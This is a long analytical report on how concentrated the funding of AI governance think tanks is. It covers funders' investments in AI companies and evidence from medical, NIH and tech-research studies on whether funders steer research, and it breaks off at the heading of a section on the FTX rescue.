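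An average for the field can hide organisations that rely on one funder almost completely. Epoch AI, which publishes data that governance researchers use, is unusually open about this. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more since 2022, nearly all with amounts:

| Donor | Total, 2022 to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 |
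| Jaan Tallinn, directly | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 96 percent of this money. The concentration index is 0.91, and the effective number of donors is 1.1. Since the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money, two fortunes account for 98 percent of the total.

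In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in general support, nearly half of everything it has given the organisation. Coefficient Giving's share is still 93 percent without that month's donations, so this one grant does not explain the result.

Counting contracts would lower Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income. Epoch AI also earns money from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the EU AI Office, the British government, several investment firms and others, but it does not state the amounts. Contract income would have to be about $10 million to bring the share down to 80 percent, and about $46 million to bring it down to half. The list of donations also omits the amount of a gift from Schmidt Sciences and all small donations.

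Epoch AI lacks financial independence, but its editorial independence is better protected. When it considers a contract, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It does not make policy recommendations, which removes one obvious way to please a donor. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has also come as general support, though some has paid for named projects, including $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres.

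### Single organisations: GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

GovAI's dependence is harder to measure, because it thanks its institutional funders in its annual report without giving amounts. Its spending almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, and about 60 percent of that spending went on staff.

Coefficient Giving's records list amounts, but a grant often covers several years, so a fair comparison for any one year counts only that year's share of each grant. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 over two years for GovAI's general support, following earlier support in October 2024. Spread evenly, this grant comes to $200,000 a year, or 1.7 percent of what GovAI spent in 2025.

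That percentage measures one grant, not GovAI's dependence on the funder. Other grants may overlap with it, and the entry does not give the size of the October 2024 support. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave GovAI something like its average grant, that would have covered only 3 percent of the year's costs. The rest would have had to come from Coefficient Giving, Longview, individual donors or money that GovAI already held. Coefficient Giving therefore likely provided a large share, but this evidence is indirect, and GovAI could settle the matter by publishing amounts as Epoch AI does.

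Open Philanthropy's support for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies AI standards, oversight of computing power and international governance, included a grant of $2,916,898. The grant was for salaries and other operating costs, including training for researchers. Open Philanthropy also recommended a separate grant of $828,049 for the same purposes, following support in January 2024.

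The two grants total $3.7 million. At GovAI's 2025 spending of about $340,000 per full-time staff member, that would pay for 11 people for a year. This estimate is conservative because GovAI's spending also covered fellowships and fitting out a new office. The grants are clearly large enough to matter to a small think tank, but their share of the institute's income can't be calculated without knowing its total income.

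Both grants paid for salaries and running costs rather than a particular study, so losing a renewal would be especially dangerous.

### The billion-dollar totals

Public arguments about this funding usually cite much larger totals. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused groups that warn about AI of manufacturing public distrust. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt calculated that these donors had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy the largest donor.

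In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map of the funding, with a total of nearly $3 billion. The figure combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving. Including transfers can count regranted money twice, and projected giving may never happen.

The $3 billion total is still believable as an order of magnitude if it combines money given with money expected. Funders gave $554 million in 2025 and may give $1.78 billion in 2026, which already comes to $2.3 billion. The total would be several times too high as an estimate of a lobby's yearly budget.

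Weiss-Blatt's basic finding, that a few connected donors supply most of the money, agrees with the concentration figures. But a total for one network can't show its share of the money spent on the AI debate without comparable figures for AI companies, governments and foundations outside the network. A total for groups that warn about AI also combines research with campaigning, although a donor's influence on a think tank's findings is a different problem from its support for a group that openly campaigns for a ban.

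The Bull Moose Project, a conservative American group, gives an even larger figure. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes and disputes the *New York Post*'s coverage of the group's report. According to that coverage, a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges. Just over $611 million, about a tenth of the spending, reportedly went to political candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations.

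The gap probably reflects money for other causes. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving had given away about $7 billion in total by September 2026, and much of that went to global health and animal welfare. The $5.9 billion figure is plausible for everything these donors support, from vaccines to housing reform, but would be far too high for AI policy alone.

### Which funders invested in AI companies

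Moskovitz and Tallinn made their first fortunes elsewhere, but both later invested in Anthropic. According to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn led the company's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and observes Anthropic's board meetings. Anthropic's announcement of the round listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures) among the other investors.

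Four of the eight funders active in 2025 therefore have a direct link to that round: Coefficient Giving through Moskovitz, the Survival and Flourishing Fund through Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences through Schmidt, and Macroscopic Ventures in its own right. Together they gave $475 million, or 86 percent of the year's total. That figure doesn't measure how much of the money came from Anthropic shares, because most of Moskovitz's giving predates any profit on Anthropic, and an investor can fund grants from other assets.

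Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which KQED describes as a record. At that valuation, even a 0.1% stake would be worth $1.5 billion, 50% more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

The 2021 announcement lists Moskovitz as an investor, but it does not show the current size of any stake that he, Tuna or Good Ventures holds. Later funding rounds reduce early investors' percentages, and investors can sell shares or give them to charity. American private foundations have to list their investments in their annual tax returns, but those returns do not include shares that a donor holds personally or through a private company. Chen's view of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's exposure to AI is still only a suspicion.

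*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. That figure matches OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, so the stake may be worth considerably more now. How much the foundation can give in grants depends directly on the value of the company it oversees.

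The new funder makes the 2026 figures look less concentrated than they otherwise would, because it is large and has its own staff and priorities. But its wealth comes from the same industry. Together with the four funders linked to Anthropic's 2021 round, it accounts for nearly 80 percent of expected giving in 2026.

### The Anthropic pledges

Several kinds of charitable money will come from Anthropic, and they differ in who controls them. In October 2026 the company pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) valued the pledge at around $100 billion, based on the $2 trillion valuation investors then expected. At the actual valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledge is worth $75 billion, and that figure will change with the share price.

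The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to Olson. This form lets it give to non-profits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. It has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use, while much of Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company. AI governance think tanks may therefore receive little of this money.

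Gifts from Anthropic's co-founders and employees are more likely to reach AI governance research groups. The co-founders have personally pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and each can choose where the money goes. Anthropic also ran a matching programme for early employees, adding three dollars for every dollar an employee donated. The company says about half of its staff take part in donation matching.

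A think tank could receive wealth from Anthropic as a grant from the company's fund, a personal gift from a founder, or a Coefficient Giving grant funded by an employee's donation. Whether a think tank's rule against company money covers all three depends on the rule's wording.

### A projected $40 billion a year

Smith reports the most widely quoted forecast of what these pledges could mean, which is Berger's estimate that new AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The estimate relies on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10 percent of that each year, they would give $37 billion.

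Both companies would have to list successfully, and so far Anthropic has done so at a lower valuation than investors had hoped for in October. The donors would also have to spend quickly. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, Geneva Global, a consultancy that advises donors, expects the spending rate to end up "closer to the floor than the ceiling". American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be $18.5 billion a year on the same $370 billion. Limited liability companies have no minimum. Stan rightly describes Berger's figure as a projection, not a commitment, and Berger says that Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" how much of the money it will receive.

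The forecast of $37 billion a year covers donations to all causes. If donors sent 5 percent of that to AI safety, the extra $1.85 billion a year would slightly exceed the total that the field's main funders expect to give in 2026.

What this would do to concentration depends almost entirely on who hands out the money. Suppose the $1.85 billion came on top of expected giving for 2026:

| Who distributes the new money | HHI | Effective number of funders |
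|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, all of it | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, half each | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| A large number of small, independent donors | 0.09 | 11 |

Smith expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new philanthropy. If so, the field's income could double and its funding remain about as concentrated as before. Funding would become less concentrated only if thousands of new millionaires made their own decisions, and most of them have no experience judging research proposals. Even then, their fortunes would tend to rise and fall together.

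### Incentives and conduct

A funder who owns shares in an AI company such as Anthropic has a financial interest in how it is regulated, and could gain from either weak or strong rules. Strict safety requirements would cost Anthropic money and might slow it down, but they could also help it if smaller competitors found them harder to meet or if customers trusted the company more as a result. A think tank's support for regulation therefore does not by itself show whose interests it serves.

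A pledge to give the shares away changes a donor's incentive but does not remove it. A donor who will give away 80 percent of a fortune has less personal wealth at stake, but can still fund more of the work they believe in when the shares rise. Even a donor with no interest in personal wealth might therefore want the company to do well, and so might an employee of a foundation whose budget depends on those shares.

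Apart from any investments, Coefficient Giving has a further interest in the AI industry because it hopes to attract new donors there. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. It also funds organisations that test, advise and criticise AI companies, and a grantmaker in that position might hesitate to fund work that would embarrass a company full of potential donors. Berger rejects the idea that the organisation is close to one company: "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

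Grantees can also have their own investments. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares will gain value when its work matters most. This is sensible financial planning, but Epoch AI also publishes influential forecasts of AI progress, so it has a small financial stake in how investors react to them. Epoch AI discloses this policy, so readers can take it into account.

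None of this shows that a funder has acted on a financial interest, and some of the evidence suggests otherwise. The speed limits and off-switches that Tallinn favours could easily reduce the value of an AI company's shares. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, is a more direct example. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and notes that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on how it calculates the ratings. But the newsletter also reports three downgrades and acknowledges that SaferAI's evaluations are "not simply friendly".

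The newsletter's complaint is about disclosure. Its argument is that if an early investor in a drug company paid for the institute that evaluated the drug, conflict-of-interest rules would require the institute to disclose the funding, however critical its findings. No regulator requires such disclosure in AI safety, and according to the newsletter, SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

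The downgrades are limited evidence about conduct, because nobody can know what the ratings would have been with a different funder. Stronger evidence would come from comparing how the same organisation treats companies its funders own and companies they don't, or how evaluators with different funders rate the same company. Outsiders can make these comparisons only if funders disclose what they own and when they acquired it.

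## Studies that measure funders' influence on research

Medical researchers have compared company-funded studies with other studies for decades, and the company-funded ones more often favour the company's product. Economists have measured how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics. No published study appears to have tested whether longtermist money changes the conclusions of AI governance research. Studies closer to AI mostly count ties between funders and researchers, which shows where influence could occur but not whether it has.

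### Clinical trials

Clinical trials suit this kind of research because most trial reports state who funded them, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to combine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a typical method, which is to collect the trials in some area of medicine, sort them by funder, and compare the outcomes.

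Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials, in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the drug or device worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 in every 100 independent trials found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that 76 in every 100 company trials did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show a difference in either direction.

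Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference by sponsor in how well studies randomised patients, followed them up or reported all their outcomes. Company-sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment.

But a company can run a trial properly and still choose a comparison that it expects its drug to win. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. None of those comparisons would show that a rival's drug works better. Companies may also mostly sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, which would raise their success rate without any bias in the trials. The pooled ratios combine the effects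 of all these causes.

One of the review's smaller results comes closer to isolating funders' influence on conclusions. Across six papers, conclusions agreed with results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Choosing a promising drug does not explain this disagreement, because it would improve a study's results and conclusions together. Researchers could run the same check on think tanks by asking whether an executive summary makes stronger claims than the chapters support.

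*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80 percent of those that also had other funders. A second funder may make researchers more cautious, or companies may share the cost of projects they are less sure about.

Nutrition research shows a larger gap. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study than when no company had. Among 35 studies that tested an intervention, none of the 16 funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, while 7 of the other 19 did. If funding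 made no difference, the chance of all seven unfavourable results falling in the second group would be under 1 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, manufacturers may have chosen questions on which their drinks would do well.

### Research agendas

Fabbri and colleagues reviewed evidence on which research questions companies fund. According to the University of Sydney (2018), they found 36 articles from different fields, 19 of which showed that industry tends to favour research on things it can sell. This count doesn't measure the size of the effect, and the other 17 articles may have examined different aspects of agenda-setting.

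An earlier study by Fabbri and colleagues found that 40 percent of projects sponsored by the food industry concerned lack of physical activity, while 10 percent concerned highly processed food. This imbalance suited companies that would rather see obesity blamed on inactivity than on their products, even though research on exercise is useful and every one of the projects could have been honest and well designed.

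Studies of universities disagree about whether company money skews academic agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* attributes this disagreement partly to method, because earlier studies relied on interviews, surveys or individual cases, and researchers may not notice outside influences on their choice of topic.

Internal documents can settle questions about a funder's influence that statistics leave open. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts how the Council for Tobacco Research, an American industry body, boasted in 1986 of spending over $130 million on independent research that had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Documents disclosed through litigation in the 1990s showed that the people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking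 was dangerous. Without those documents, an outsider would have seen a large, generous research programme without much focus.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best evidence on whether funders steer research comes from a non-commercial funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH lets most scientists propose their own ideas, but also sets aside money for topics of its choosing, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each of these targeted competitions offered roughly $2–3 million. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied 453 of these competitions from 2006 to 2009, along with what NIH applicants published before and after them.

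*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares scientists whose NIH proposals were equally good but had different chances of being funded. The NIH judges the quality of proposals in groups organised by scientific field, but proposals compete for money within institutes organised mostly by disease, so a proposal's chances can be lower because its institute has a tighter budget that year. Grant winners probably had better proposals than losers to begin with, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. Because Myers compared scientists with equally good proposals, any later difference between them came from the grant and not from the quality of their ideas.

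Applicants who won NIH funding published more than those who did not, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had requested. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much funding it would take to change the direction of their work. A scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30 percent, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a qualitatively small change would take an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), adds that targeted competitions may still be worth their extra cost because they attracted more productive scientists.

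*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that scientists mostly entered funding competitions that were already close to their own research. Being in the top percentile of similarity between a scientist's work and a competition's topic had about 100 times the effect on entry of being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted more applicants, but had a much smaller effect than similarity.

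*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far researchers moved from their existing work across millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new research falls steeply with distance. This gives scientists good reason to stay with their existing subjects, since a biologist who moves to an unfamiliar one for funding can expect the resulting paper to have less influence.

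Persuading a researcher to change topics probably takes less money in AI governance. A policy researcher has no laboratory to re-equip, and many people in the field are early in their careers. NIH applicants could also go back to proposing their own ideas to the same agency, while a governance researcher who dislikes one funder's topics has fewer alternatives. At GovAI's 2025 rate of spending, $4 million would cover about 12 staff members for a year, and one of them seems very unlikely to need that much to switch from compute policy to liability law. The fading of a funder's influence after a grant ends is not very reassuring either, since a think tank whose main funder keeps renewing its grants may never return to its old interests.

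The terms of a grant also affect how people work. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) presented hypothetical grants with randomly varied features to academics in a nationally representative survey. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. Random assignment rules out selection, although people may behave differently when the money is real. Think tanks rarely offer anything like tenure, so longer grants may encourage less risk-taking among their researchers than funders hope.

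### Company money in AI and technology research

Abdalla and Abdalla were among the first to count how many AI academics had received company funding. They studied 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, using a list of "Big Tech" companies that included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could establish the funding history of 149 professors. Of these, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point in their careers. The share for all 267 is between 29 percent, if none of the others had received such money, and 73 percent, if all of them had.

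Abdalla and Abdalla found that 19 of 33 professors (58 percent) who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 had received funding from technology companies. Counting student funding and past jobs as well raises the number to 32. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this dependence lets companies influence what AI ethicists work on.

The study's tables weaken the suggestion that companies single out ethicists. Of the 83 AI professors with known funding, 48 (58 percent) had received company money, the same share as among the ethicists. Companies seem to fund AI researchers in general, including those who write about ethics. The study also did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, and it counted an award from ten years ago the same as a current grant.

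Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, went further by linking funding to topics. They collected 295 articles on social media by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for each author's ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted jobs, grants and joint papers with company employees as ties if they fell within the journal's disclosure period. They found ties for 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent disclosed any link to industry.

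A small group of academics had most of the ties to companies. Twenty-one percent of authors had a tie, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company support and collaboration. Authors who wrote six or more of these articles almost always had a tie, as did about a third of the journals' academic editors.

Articles with company ties made up about half of the research on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis, as would be expected in every subject area if company money had no connection with topic. But ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern fits the worry that companies prefer research on users to research on products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether ties changed researchers' priorities or companies chose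 researchers whose priorities already suited them.

Technical choices, such as the threshold for statistical significance, can also influence a study's conclusions. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, compare two standards in research involving Meta. When company researchers looked for benefits to users' wellbeing, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that a result at least this large would arise less than one time in ten if there were no real effect. Joint research with academics on the 2020 American election used stricter rules that correct for testing many outcomes. In that research, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by an estimated 2.6 percent. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and the equivalent figure was 0.076 after it, so the researchers treated the result as not significant,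 although it would still have passed the looser test. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but the standards were inconsistent, and readers can notice this only by comparing papers.

### Studies of the AI safety community

Research on effective altruism's part in AI safety has focused on people and their networks. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, examines online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. It argues that these activities sustain a single community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a club, reads its books and forums, and then chooses a career in AI. The student's views form before any grant arrives, as they would if funders selected people who already agreed with them. But philanthropists also pay for some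 of the clubs and career advice, so a study that begins with the first research grant would miss any earlier influence from funding.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* finds 83.1 percent homophily, the tendency of like to connect with like, in a network of 6,442 AI safety and AI ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Two equally large groups that mixed at random would have 50 percent of their ties within their own group, and groups of unequal size would have more. A few authors account for much of the contact between the two fields. The network contains no funding data, and researchers who read different books and attend different conferences might separate without any influence from donors.

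*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews the AI safety literature and finds a wide range of motives and topics, extending well beyond existential risk. The field is therefore broader than critics of longtermist funding sometimes suggest, which is evidence against the idea that a few donors have narrowed all of AI safety to their main concern. The review is weaker evidence about governance think tanks, which depend on those donors more heavily than university computer scientists do.

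*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset posted on the forum LessWrong, compares grants on each topic with the number of papers about it. Its author compiled 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 by hand. Grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and ran ahead of publications. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, publications ran ahead of grants. Papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for it.

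The governance figures could mean that funding drew researchers to the subject, or that a funder anticipated its growth. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would have increased both grants and papers anyway. The paper counts come from keyword searches of a preprint server, so they miss many think tank reports. The interpretability figures at least show that a topic can grow quickly with little dedicated philanthropic money, probably because AI companies do much of the work themselves.

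Bak-Coleman links to a paper on emerging trends, hosted by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, to support the claim that many AI evaluators have "grown on a wave of effective altruism money". This could be true even if the money never altered a finding. Bak-Coleman is now collecting data on the connections between AI companies, effective altruist charities and academic research.

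The main studies differ in what they measured and in whether their design can separate selection from steering:

| Study | Funder | What it measured | Can it separate selection from steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | Drug and device companies | Results and conclusions | No |
| University of Sydney | Companies in many industries | Topics | No |
| Myers | US National Institutes of Health | Topics and output | Yes, for the effect of winning a grant |
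| Myers and Tham | Hypothetical | Intended research strategy | Yes, but only for stated intentions |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Technology companies | Financial ties | No |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Social media companies | Financial and social ties, topics | No |
| Ahmed and colleagues | None in particular | Social ties and practices | No |
| *Mind the Gap!* | None | Social ties | No |
| *A genealogy of AI safety* | Philanthropies and governments | Grants and papers by topic | No |

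None of the nine studies isolated the effect of a grant on research conclusions. The Cochrane review was the only one that measured conclusions, and only the two studies by Myers could isolate the effect of a grant.

### How far the results carry over to philanthropy

The strongest reason to expect less bias in longtermist research than in company research is that the funders' incentives differ. A drug company loses money when a trial goes badly, whatever its managers believe about the drug, while a philanthropist who learns that AI is less dangerous than expected can move the money to fighting malaria, and might be glad to know. Applying the figure of 1.27 from medicine to think tank papers would therefore be a mistake.

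The motives of foundations and companies differ less than they seem to. Foundation staff have spent years building programmes on the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they would lose standing if it proved wrong. Some donors also have investments in AI companies. And sincere believers may be less strict with arguments they agree with and not notice, whereas a company's lawyers usually favour such arguments knowingly.

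The NIH is a better comparison than a drug company for how longtermist funders might influence the choice of research topics. The NIH has no product to sell, but its grant competitions still moved scientists toward the subjects it chose. Few people would call this corruption, since the competitions were meant to direct research. Philanthropic calls for proposals work in much the same way, so longtermist funding probably affects what AI governance researchers study.

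Researchers who study funding also worry about funders that don't seek profit. *How governments influence public health research*, a literature review, warns that government involvement can pull research away from academic practice and endanger its integrity.

Conclusions are harder to compare. A company that funds a drug trial wants it to show that the drug works. But a paper on whether chip export rules should cover cloud computing has no conclusion that would obviously please a longtermist donor, and Coefficient Giving's own staff might disagree about the question. A researcher would have to decide in advance which conclusions count as favourable. These could include a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe, support for stricter rules on frontier companies, and the absence of criticism of the funder.

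Medicine also has thousands of trials run without company money, which can be compared with company-funded ones. In AI governance, nearly all of the most prolific researchers may have had a longtermist grant at some point, just as nearly all of the most prolific social media researchers had ties to companies. Government-funded research could provide part of a comparison group. *A genealogy of AI safety* attributes about $159 million to Britain's AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it, but much of that money pays for technical work, and a ministry has its own policy preferences.

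Bias in AI governance research is more worrying than bias in medicine because it could last much longer before anyone corrected it. Other researchers can repeat a drug trial, and patients' experience eventually shows when a drug doesn't work, but nobody can run a trial to check a forecast about catastrophe in the 2030s.

### Comparing applicants near the cut-off

A funder that scores its applications could find out what its money does. Suppose grantmakers score each proposal from 0 to 100 and fund those that reach 70. Applicants with 69 and 71 are probably very similar, and small accidents of judgement decide which side of the line they fall on. If their work later differs, the grant is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and its basic form is:

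Y = α + τF + β(S − c) + γF(S − c) + ε

Y is the outcome, such as how strongly a researcher's later work supports a policy that the funder favours. S is the application's score and c is the cut-off. F is 1 for applicants who reached the cut-off and 0 for the others. α is the expected outcome just below the cut-off, and the terms with β and γ allow outcomes to rise or fall with the score on each side of it. ε is everything else that affects the outcome. τ is the jump in outcomes at the cut-off, which is the effect of reaching it.

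The design separates selection from steering because both groups applied and both scored close to the cut-off. If funders only choose people who already agree with them, agreement will rise with the score but will not jump at the cut-off. If agreement jumps there even in papers that applicants wrote before the funding call opened, the groups differed from the start.

To test whether funding affects topics, researchers could measure how closely each applicant's later work matches the subjects in the funder's call for applications, much as Myers did with the NIH. To test whether it affects conclusions, they could ask readers who don't know who received money to rate each paper's claims against a list fixed in advance. These readers could also compare each paper's summary with its evidence, as in the Cochrane review.

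A study that compared only the papers of funded and rejected applicants would be biased, because some rejected applicants will leave the field and stop writing papers. Those who stay may be the most committed to the funder's concerns, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. It would be better to survey every applicant when they apply and again two years later, wherever they work by then.

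Many rejected applicants will find money elsewhere. Suppose 90 percent of applicants just above the cut-off end up with funding, compared with 30 percent of those just below it. Reaching the cut-off then raises the chance of funding by only 60 percentage points. If funding shifts people's views by 20 points, the two groups' views would differ by only 12 points. Dividing 12 by 0.6 gives the true effect of 20, provided that reaching the cut-off affects views only through funding.

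The field's small size is a serious obstacle to such studies. If half of unfunded researchers support some policy, a simple randomised comparison would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 70 percent among funded researchers. Detecting a rise to 60 percent would take about 385 in each group. With the leakage between groups just described, detecting even the larger effect would take about 265 in each group. A cut-off study needs still more people, because it also has to estimate the slopes on either side of the cut-off. Only some of the 226 grants that Coefficient Giving published in 2025 went to applicants near any cut-off. Unless several funders pooled several years of records, the study would detect only very large effects.

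Coefficient Giving's grantmakers use judgement and may not give every proposal a numerical score. They would have to record a score before each decision, without raising it to get a favoured proposal past the funding threshold. Public records are no substitute. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, only 14 percent of the years of company funding they found also appeared in public sources. They also kept their dataset private because they could not anonymise it. Rejected applicants in a field as small as AI governance would be just as easy to identify, so the analysts would need confidential access and should preferably be paid by someone other than Coefficient Giving.

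A jump at the cut-off could have more than one cause. A grant gives someone two years to think about AI risk full time, and the arguments may persuade them to share the funder's fears. Comparing these grantees with people who won similar grants from a government or a university would help identify the cause. If both groups became equally worried, the cause would more likely be the work than the donor.

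The study would also miss the effect on people who changed their topics in order to apply, since they would be among both the funded and the rejected applicants. A survey experiment modeled on Myers and Tham could cheaply measure some of what the study misses. Researchers would see a hypothetical grant whose source, length and chance of renewval varied at random, then choose which question to study and whether to publish a result that embarrassed the funder. If they were more cautious when the named funder was the one that might renew their grant, that would be direct evidence of self-censorship, at least in what people say they would do.

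## What happened when funders withdrew

When a funder withdraws suddenly, its grantees lose money but have the same beliefs as before, so if their work then changes, the lost money is a likely reason. This makes a sudden withdrawal a kind of natural experiment. There have been two such withdrawals in longtermist funding. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, and in 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding certain kinds of work. Both cases show how quickly an organisation can lose its income and who then decides whether it survives. They provide much less evidence that researchers changed their conclusions.

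### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund gave away money from Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses. It launched in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. In June 2022 it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, totaling $20 million across technical and governance work.

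One of the fund's largest grants with a clear link to governance was $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists, for a researcher and an assistant to work on AI policy and high-skilled immigration for three years. The fund lasted less than nine months. It also gave Longview $15 million to make its own grants, so some of the fund's money reached longtermist projects under Longview's name.

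The fund had given more than 100 regrantors their own budgets, and they chose 60 of the 76 AI grants. But the money for all of these budgets came from one fortune, and when it disappeared, the regrantors all lost their funding at once.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, some researchers at top universities never received the money the fund had promised, while others were trying to repay their grants before a court could order them to.

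Some grantees lost money they had already received. FTX's bankruptcy estate pursued past donations, and Effective Ventures agreed to return about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. Effective Ventures was GovAI's fiscal sponsor at the time. A project that is legally part of a larger charity is exposed to claims over money it never asked for, though the sponsorship alone does not show that GovAI paid any of the settlement.

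Such claims can reach money that has passed through several charities, as a grant outside AI shows. GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Ventures Fund, and passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. Two years later, GiveWell returned $625,000 to the estate from its unrestricted funds, which protected those charities from similar claims. A young think tank with a few months' reserves could not easily have done the same.

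### The rescue and its price

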